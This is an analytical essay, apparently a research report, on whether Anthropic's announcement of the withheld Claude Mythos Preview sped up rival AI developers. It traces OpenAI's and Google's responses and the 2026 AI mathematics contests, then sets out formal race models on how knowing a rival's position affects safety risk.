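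OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-5.5, the longest part of the work, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud" and that Altman expected to have it in "a few weeks". Comments in *GPT5.5 released*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, place the end of pretraining around 24 March and note that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5. Even counting from the leak in March, OpenAI would have had less than eight weeks to respond.

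This argument is stronger for pretraining than for the later stages of training. OpenAI may have been training GPT-5.5 in early April and could have added cybersecurity exercises late in the process. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) says that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before the release, which leaves little of the sixteen days for new training. OpenAI could much more easily have changed the launch date, the marketing, or the rules about who could use the model.

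### Changed launches

OpenAI made several such decisions during the two months. On 9 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. Five days later, OpenAI introduced for vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests, and began extending its "trusted access" programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. GPT-5.5 followed with stricter filters on risky cyber requests, and on 7 May OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a more permissive version.

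Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, wrote that GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of these launches, appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) also presented it as an answer to Anthropic, and both based this mostly on the dates.

OpenAI had been moving in this direction for months. It added safeguards specific to cybersecurity with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That month, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quoted the company as saying it was planning as though each new model could reach its "high" level of cyber capability. OpenAI opened the trusted access programme in February. Its announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), presents the model as preparation for OpenAI's own more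 capable models and doesn't mention Anthropic.

A company would not normally admit to copying a rival, so the omission proves little. The two-day gap before the Axios report is better evidence, since OpenAI could hardly have thought of a product and nearly finished it in that time. Anthropic's announcement may have led OpenAI to launch the product sooner or offer it to more people, but it probably did not give OpenAI the idea.

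If OpenAI was reacting to Mythos Preview, it did so partly by loosening restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models do towards checking who uses them. Thousands of people could now apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions, while Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations to use Mythos Preview. The wider access may help defenders whom Anthropic left out. It also gives more people a chance to misuse the model, although GPT-5.4-Cyber was weaker than Mythos Preview.

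GPT-5.5 seems to have arrived roughly on time. Altman's estimate of a "few weeks", counted from 24 March, is consistent with its release on 23 April, so Mythos Preview probably sped it up by a couple of weeks at most. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, notes that it came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 and connects this pace with competition for business customers. OpenAI's comparison table sets GPT-5.5 against Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which customers could buy, and leaves out Mythos Preview. This omission would be expected if released products drive the race, but a company may also leave out a competitor that would beat it.

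There is one faint sign of haste in the safety work. A commenter in *GPT5.5 released* thought that OpenAI had copied a section of GPT-5.5's system card from GPT-5.4's and forgotten to change the model's name. If so, someone was probably in a hurry, but OpenAI was releasing a new model every six weeks and had reasons to hurry even without Anthropic's announcement.

Google later offered Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cybersecurity partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. But this was in September, more than three months after Fable 5 went on sale.

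### Changed research

Google provides the best-documented change in research. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* relays a report that Google DeepMind had formed a team of researchers and engineers to improve its coding models, with Google co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* quotes a memo in which Brin told staff to close the gap urgently "to win the final sprint". Woo's *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team* reports that Google reorganised the team within months to change how the company trained its models.

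This is a race effect, since Google moved researchers and altered its training because a competitor was ahead. But Capital Brief attributes the pressure to recent models that Anthropic had already released, and reports that DeepMind's researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools outperformed Gemini. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026), published two weeks after the Mythos announcement, also describes leaders who were anxious because rivals offered businesses more effective and popular tools.

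Mythos Preview could have added to that anxiety. Google was a Glasswing partner, and a manager who already feared that Gemini was behind Anthropic's products would worry more after seeing a stronger model that Anthropic had not released. An announcement might therefore matter most to a rival that has already lost customers to the same company. No one has published a memo or budget from Google that would separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of Anthropic's existing products.

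OpenAI had also moved resources, but before the announcement. In the memo about Spud, Altman said the company would shut down its Sora video app to free computing power for the new model and other priorities. The Decoder put this in the context of Anthropic's success with business customers, particularly through Claude Code, a coding tool already on the market.

A rival that started training a new model on 8 April would have had little to show by 9 June, so the lack of an obvious new project in those two months is weak evidence that the announcement did not affect research. Later projects could equally have been responses to Fable 5.

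### Changed rhetoric

The announcement's influence is easier to see in how OpenAI described its policy. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads like a criticism of Glasswing, whose partners Anthropic had individually chosen a week earlier. About two weeks later, OpenAI published an action plan for "democratizing" AI-powered defence. OpenAI may have believed in wide access all along, but the announcement let it contrast its policy with Anthropic's.

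Governments responded mainly with warnings. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AI's cyber capabilities were advancing much faster than the government had expected. AISI later said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together prompted international warnings, so the withheld model was not the only cause.

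None of this advice would make an AI developer go faster. It is the kind of preparation that supporters of disclosure hope for, and it began within weeks. A government would need longer to respond by funding AI development. China added AI to its list of megaprojects eleven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the lack of a comparable programme after two months is weak evidence that Mythos Preview won't lead to one.

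Anthropic's partners did spend more effort on defence. Epoch AI found that 21 prominent organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The model may have been better at finding flaws, but the organisations were also looking much harder, with $100 million of free use available. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

### The wider trend

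If the announcement had sped up the whole field, the effect might show in measurements of progress. AISI estimates how long cybersecurity tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress.

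The announcement can't explain this jump, because by then Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview and OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-5.5. The two companies beat the trend at about the same time, before either could react to the other's result, which suggests a common cause, such as larger models or better training methods.

These measurements would miss a modest effect. If the announcement made a rival release its next model a month early, that model could complete tasks about 16% longer than the trend predicts for its release date, assuming a doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI's estimates for the newest models are much too imprecise to show a 16% difference, because the models complete nearly all of its longest tasks and only six tasks take a human eight hours or more. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5, from one to five months ahead, is also too wide to show a one-month change.

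A large effect lasting a year or more would show up as a steeper trend in benchmark scores. Larger computing budgets or better training methods could also steepen the trend, so the cause would still be uncertain. Benchmarks also can't show whether a company has cut its safety testing or moved staff from one field to another.

Models with published weights, many of them Chinese, offer another check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The narrower gap does not by itself show that Chinese developers sped up after April.

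The dates don't support the claim that rivals sped up after Claude Mythos Preview. On AISI's figures, DeepSeek V4-Pro came out about five months after a closed model from November 2025, which is too soon after the 7 April announcement for a new training run to have produced it. GLM-5.2 followed in June. AISI also measured the gaps for both models against closed models that were on sale by February 2026, and says its result does not predict whether open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

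If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 even if nobody had reacted to the announcement. A much earlier match would have been a sign that someone had sped up. A later one would be hard to interpret, because developers of open models could not train on the answers of a model they weren't allowed to use.

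## The contest in mathematics between unreleased models

OpenAI and Anthropic have competed in mathematics with unreleased models, publishing only the proofs. Claude Mythos Preview gave rivals a coming product to worry about, but proofs don't directly bring in customers, so this contest is closer to what might happen between study-only developers. Neither company is such a developer, though. OpenAI is working to release the model behind its results but has given no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

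### The Olympiad and a withdrawn claim

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of the year below 20%. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had achieved the same score, with its proofs marked by the Olympiad's graders.

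Google can't have built its model in response, because both companies had tested their models on an exam from that same week. OpenAI's preparation alone took far longer than two days. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a core team of three who spent two months on the final push. Rivalry may have affected the date of the announcement, since the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, according to Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. (OpenAI staff said that an organiser had asked them only to wait for the closing ceremony.)

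Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could already use, could also solve five of the problems when they made it check and correct its own proofs. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which by its own account also reached gold-medal level. By that account, an open model had matched a withheld one in about four months. But DeepSeek had been publishing mathematical models since early 2024, so it may well have done this anyway.

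In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

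The Decoder wrote that the episode added to the impression that OpenAI was careless and under pressure. That seems plausible, but no one at OpenAI has said publicly that competition caused the mistake. If the claim had stood, a rival might have paid for work on open problems because of a result that didn't exist. Bloom could correct it within days because GPT-5 had pointed to papers that anyone could read. OpenAI did get a real result of this kind in May 2026, when an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

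### A rumour and 10,000 agents

Announcements came faster in the summer of 2026. In July Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis, posted that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry. Anthropic then reported that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptography. A few days later OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September. Willison (2026) called this OpenAI's "turn to flex", but only the order of the dates suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.

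The evidence for September is much better. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids with friction, such as water, move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related questions for about a year. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

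They had not announced it. On 31 August Alpöge posted two words, "Augustus Mirabilis", and people at OpenAI took them to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports. The next day OpenAI heard rumours that two of the problems had fallen, and it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what followed:

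- Groups of AI agents worked on different versions of each problem, and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, the Euler question without an outside force, in about 50 hours.
- OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to build on.
- On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that a fluid with friction can also break down under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

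Sam Altman confirmed why OpenAI had tried, writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This is a race effect for which both the date and the stated reason are known. It is also evidence against the strongest form of the view that only released products matter, because OpenAI reacted to news of a proof that could not have taken any customers from it.

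The rumour was wrong. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not solved Navier–Stokes or any other Millennium problem, so OpenAI was responding to a result that did not yet exist, which it had taken as proof that such a result was possible. The pair's silence did not prevent this reaction and, if anything, left OpenAI free to imagine a bigger result than the real one.

The rumour probably affected when OpenAI made its attempt more than whether it made one. OpenAI also attributes the attempt to a sudden jump in the abilities of its new model, which it had been training since 28 August. The company was also looking for harder tests because its models had outgrown its existing mathematics benchmarks. Without the rumour, it would quite possibly still have tried the Millennium problems within weeks.

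### The dispute over credit

OpenAI contacted the pair on 6 September to propose a joint announcement, and only then learned that they had solved the Euler problem. The talks failed. Buckmaster posted the pair's papers just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI published its proof about 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Unlike the two Olympiad announcements, these came close together because each side knew about the other. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the pair had to release their work "far earlier than planned". Buckmaster apologised for the state of one paper, which he called "AI slop".

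Accounts of the talks conflict, and TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports both. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. He also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat.

Bubeck denies ever asking to take Alpöge's name off his own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. He said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for the remark about a career and says he retracted it at once. Altman backed him. No independent person has checked either account.

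The two accounts agree that Alpöge's employer was an obstacle. Alpöge and Buckmaster describe their project as a personal collaboration. Bubeck says they had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He also says he wanted to offer them OpenAI's internal model so they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but didn't know how to give it to a competitor's employee. If Bubeck's account is right, competition between the companies hindered an ordinary scientific collaboration.

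Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had learned from the pair's work which approach to take, since they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, that the proofs differ significantly, and that it had assigned every official version of the problem to some group of agents. It also says it can't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Both teams drew heavily on published work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which could explain their similar approaches. If OpenAI's account is correct, it learned from the rumour only that a solution was possible, whereas Buckmaster suspects that it also gained some of the method.

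### Hundreds of papers, then Riemann

Later in September OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but didn't say which. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained they couldn't check such a claim. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems.

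A rival could learn more about costs from this release than from the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI put the average result at about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription service. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A research director who had thought such results needed 10,000 agents and millions of dollars could now plan a much cheaper attempt. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the model's name, although the independent panel of mathematicians it had asked how to publish wanted companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results.

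*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to the release. The economist Kevin Bryan wrote that if he ran strategy at a laboratory, his first priority would be to do the same for medicine and batteries. Bostrom's attention hazard would predict this kind of redirection, though Bryan was only giving advice. Another commenter said that his agents had already solved some of the problems using models that were on sale. If so, rivals may have learned less about the withheld model's lead than the number of papers suggested.

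One of the manuscripts, produced by OpenAI's model, contained a claimed proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly one half. If true, it would tightly limit how far the distribution of the primes can deviate from the expected pattern. The weaker form states that none of these points has a real part above 7/8.

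Alpöge began working on the full hypothesis with Claude that same day, 6 October, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. He had wanted to solve it since childhood, so OpenAI's release can't have given him the goal, though it may have persuaded him that it was time to try. His note on the proof contains better evidence that OpenAI influenced him, but on a different problem, Navier–Stokes. He praised OpenAI's "good taste" and wrote that its earlier work had shown him the problem "was going to fall", Hindustan Times reports.

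He found the Riemann proof late on 15 November and asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it. He posted it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect". The listing therefore seems to have delayed the news by several days. A company seeking the highest price for its new shares would have wanted the news out before the sale, if its lawyers had allowed it.

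The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger Navier–Stokes proof, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. They released it unedited because they feared others would publish first, according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*.

Alessandro Masullo's separate proof of the Riemann hypothesis became public hours after Alpöge's, according to Understanding AI, although Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months before. This timing makes it more likely that Alpöge's note brought forward the release of Masullo's proof.

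### What mathematicians have checked

| Result | Published (2026) | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Euler breakdown with a smooth outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 7 September | Checked in Lean |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a smooth outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Checked in Lean |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Three withdrawn and fourteen revised; about 42% of the main results in Lean soon after release |
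| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Specialists still examining it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Certified in Lean; no readable proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Masullo, without AI) | 20 November | Unfinished 900-page draft; mathematicians still reading it |

OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

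Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the famous problem. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community found that Alpöge's statement matched the definition already in Lean's standard library. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 parts of the code passed and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute requires a proof to be published, scrutinised for at least two years and generally accepted.

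ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Many outlets repeated Alpöge's statement that a written version ran to 250,000 pages. Business Standard reports that he later said this was a joke.

### Publication, effort and capability

Rivalry sped up publication. Alpöge and Buckmaster released unpolished work in September because of OpenAI, and did so again in November because they feared being beaten. They already had the results both times, so hurrying made the work less readable and gave rivals the information sooner.

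OpenAI increased its effort on mathematics at least once because of a rumour about Anthropic, diverting thousands of agents to the Millennium problems. Bubeck put the cost of the Navier–Stokes work at several million dollars, and ENTER.CO gives a reported figure of $15 million. Even the higher figure is only about 0.14% of OpenAI's operating loss for that quarter, so the company could afford to act on curiosity. It probably would not have committed a tenth of its computing power for a year because of a rumour alone.

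Interest in the field was growing before the September contest, so the contest can't explain that trend. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and specialist start-ups. It also quoted Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, who said that companies see mathematical precision as part of the route to general intelligence.

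The contest showed how good the unreleased models were and influenced what the companies used them for, but there is no evidence that it sped up general capability. OpenAI was already training its model when it heard the rumour, and the unreleased models that METR linked to Anthropic's acceleration finished training between July and October.

Mathematical work could still speed up AI eventually. OpenAI used the training system behind its Olympiad model for ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose product, so money spent on mathematics can improve other abilities. The results themselves might also help, because training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as a power of *n*, and one of the October manuscripts claims to lower the best proven exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. For *n* = 10,000, that would cut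 the work to about a third if nothing else changed. But the new method has a large fixed overhead, and nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

Only eleven weeks separated the rumour from the Riemann proof. If the contest persuaded either company to train a new model, that company probably would not have finished it by the end of November.

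## Whether knowing a rival's position increases or reduces risk

Formal models of AI races give opposite results on whether knowing a rival's position increases or reduces risk. In some, developers take fewer precautions when they can see that a rival is close, while in others they can risk slowing down only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Most of these models cover only one way an announcement can affect a rival, by changing its view of who is ahead. They assume that every developer can already build the technology, so developers learn nothing about feasibility or method from news of a rival's progress.

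### Choosing how much safety to give up

In *Racing to the precipice*, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

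A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for *enmity*. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

The paper compares three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

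| Largest possible capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing gains little by reducing safety. If it gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by only about *ε*/*μ*, since its rival's capability could be anywhere in a range of width *μ*.

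When teams know everyone's capability, a team that is slightly behind can win for certain by giving up slightly more safety than the gap between them. The leader has to cut its own safety to prevent this. It stops cutting when its rival would no longer gain from overtaking, at a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap in capability and *e* is the enmity between teams. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10% risk of disaster, while a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk.

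News of a large lead therefore makes this race safer, and news of a near tie makes it more dangerous. When enmity is high, the added risk from near ties outweighs the reduction from large leads on average. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner takes big risks only when every team is weak. As *μ* grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a near tie between the two best teams.

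The last row of the table is an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

A real laboratory knows a lot about its own AI systems and something about its rivals'. Withholding a system without announcing it moves the race closer to the case where teams know only their own capability, while announcing it moves the race closer to the case where they know everyone's. When enmity between teams is high, the race model therefore supports the argument for not announcing.

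Knowing a rival's position does less harm when firms have less to lose by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose the firms pledge half and value the good causes as much as their own profits. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.5. A leader that is 0.4 ahead raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, which cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%, even though its rival knows as much as before.

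### When small leads matter less

The highest score always wins in that model. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but made winning a matter of chance. If two states have performance levels *k₁* and *k₂* (capability minus safety, as before), the first state wins with probability

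exp(*mk₁*) / (exp(*mk₁*) + exp(*mk₂*))

The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its performance. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at *m* = 6 and a 99% chance at *m* = 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness and enmity are both high, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. In the case they plot, with enmity of 0.9, this is true above a decisiveness of about 6. At lower decisiveness, disclosure reduces the risk. A state that is nearly level gains little by cutting its precautions, because luck may decide the race anyway, while states that discover they are far apart still compete less.

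It is hard to say whether decisiveness is high or low in AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because effort then produces progress more predictably. Training a larger language model seems to fit that description. But small leads have not settled the commercial race so far, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after trailing it for years. In the model, developers' beliefs are what matter. A laboratory that expects AI to speed up AI development may think that the next small lead will be permanent, and give up more safety to get it.

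The paper illustrates its argument with four historical cases.

| Case | What states knew of each other's progress | Gap with the leader | Risk taken by the state behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| Race for long-range missiles, 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| Space race after Sputnik | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |

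The missile race is the closest of these cases to an announcement without a release. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped that the United States would think it was far behind and give up. The US Air Force did believe the country was far behind, but the United States sped up its own programme. By 1961 it had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

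Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might not have raced if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. This is doubtful, because the Soviets proved their capability with Sputnik and the Americans sped up after that too. They explain the difference by treating the gap in satellites as small and the gap in missiles as large, but the United States launched its first satellite only four months after Sputnik and tested its first long-range missile in 1958. The explanation depends on how large the Americans believed each gap to be, which is hard to establish afterwards. The cases also can't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

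South Africa's nuclear programme is better evidence that secrecy reduces risk. The country secretly assembled one weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and this did not prompt rivals to build their own.

### When followers give up

Older economic models of patent races give one reason an announcement might slow rivals down. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can drive its rivals out. Only the first firm to finish gets the patent. If the leader can match whatever a follower does, the follower will spend money on research and still lose, so it does better to quit at once. The leader then has less reason to hurry.

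The effect of knowing a rival's position depends on whether the follower can move from behind into the lead. If it can, it has a reason to stay in the race, and competition stays strong.

AI laboratories that fall behind seem to stay close enough to overtake the leader, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 after Claude Mythos Preview. Coming second also pays well, unlike in a patent race. A laboratory that learns it is six months behind can still expect billions in revenue, so an announcement probably won't persuade it to quit. An announcement is more likely to discourage rivals working on a single famous problem, or small companies that can't afford another attempt.

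News of a large gap may make a follower that stays in the race more cautious or more reckless, depending partly on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. If the rivals are very hostile, it may cut corners in a gamble for the lead.

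Developers also choose what to announce, which none of these comparisons takes into account. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons earlier work gave for a firm to reveal its progress: to show strength and commitment, to frighten cautious competitors into leaving, or to stop others from patenting the same idea. A firm that wants to discourage its rivals has a reason to exaggerate, so rivals who hear only the announcements will tend to overestimate how far ahead the others are, unless they allow for this.

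### How long a rival can race unseen

In the models of safety choices described so far, teams act once and cannot react to their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. Firms that pace themselves by matching this speed face no risk.

The paper also adds an observation lag of *L* units of time, which ends when a developer deploys its model. During the lag, a firm that stops pacing can race unseen at speed 1 and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it can't close the gap.

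Whether pacing survives depends on what a firm gains by breaking away. Future profits are discounted at rate *r*. Measured against a firm's starting rate of profit, pacing forever is worth

*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

and breaking away is worth

*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(*r* − *α* + *βg*)*s* − Λ(*s*)) d*s* + exp(*β*(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫ exp(−(*r* − *α* + *β*)*s* − Λ(*s*)) d*s*

where the second integral runs from *L* to infinity, and Λ(*s*) is the hazard that has built up after racing for a time *s*. The first part is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing. The second part is the profit earned once both firms are racing, and the factor in front of it is the lasting benefit of the lead.

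The paper's Proposition 4 classifies races by two measures of danger. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise. The *maximum hazard* is the highest level the hazard can reach.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms can't sustain pacing at any lag, because disaster is too unlikely to deter them from racing.
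- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the maximum hazard is below (1 − *g*)*α*, firms can sustain pacing only when *L* is no longer than a critical lag *L\**, at which *B*(*L\**) = *P*.
- If the effective hazard is (1 − *g*)*α* or more, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because even a firm that nobody is watching would rather not run the risk.

Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. So a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure that firms will choose it.

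### A worked example

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5 from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations and assumes a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever the leading firm is above the safety threshold. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. The hazard lies between them, so the lag matters.

Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. Racing by both firms from the start is worth 1/(3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345, so both would rather pace. With a constant hazard, the formula for breaking away simplifies to

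*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × exp(−2.4*L*)

| Lag (*L*) | Lead when the rival finds out | Value of breaking away | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.4 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.4 |

Pacing holds if the lag is no more than about 0.61. With a longer lag, each firm does better by racing in secret, and because each knows this about the other, pacing fails.

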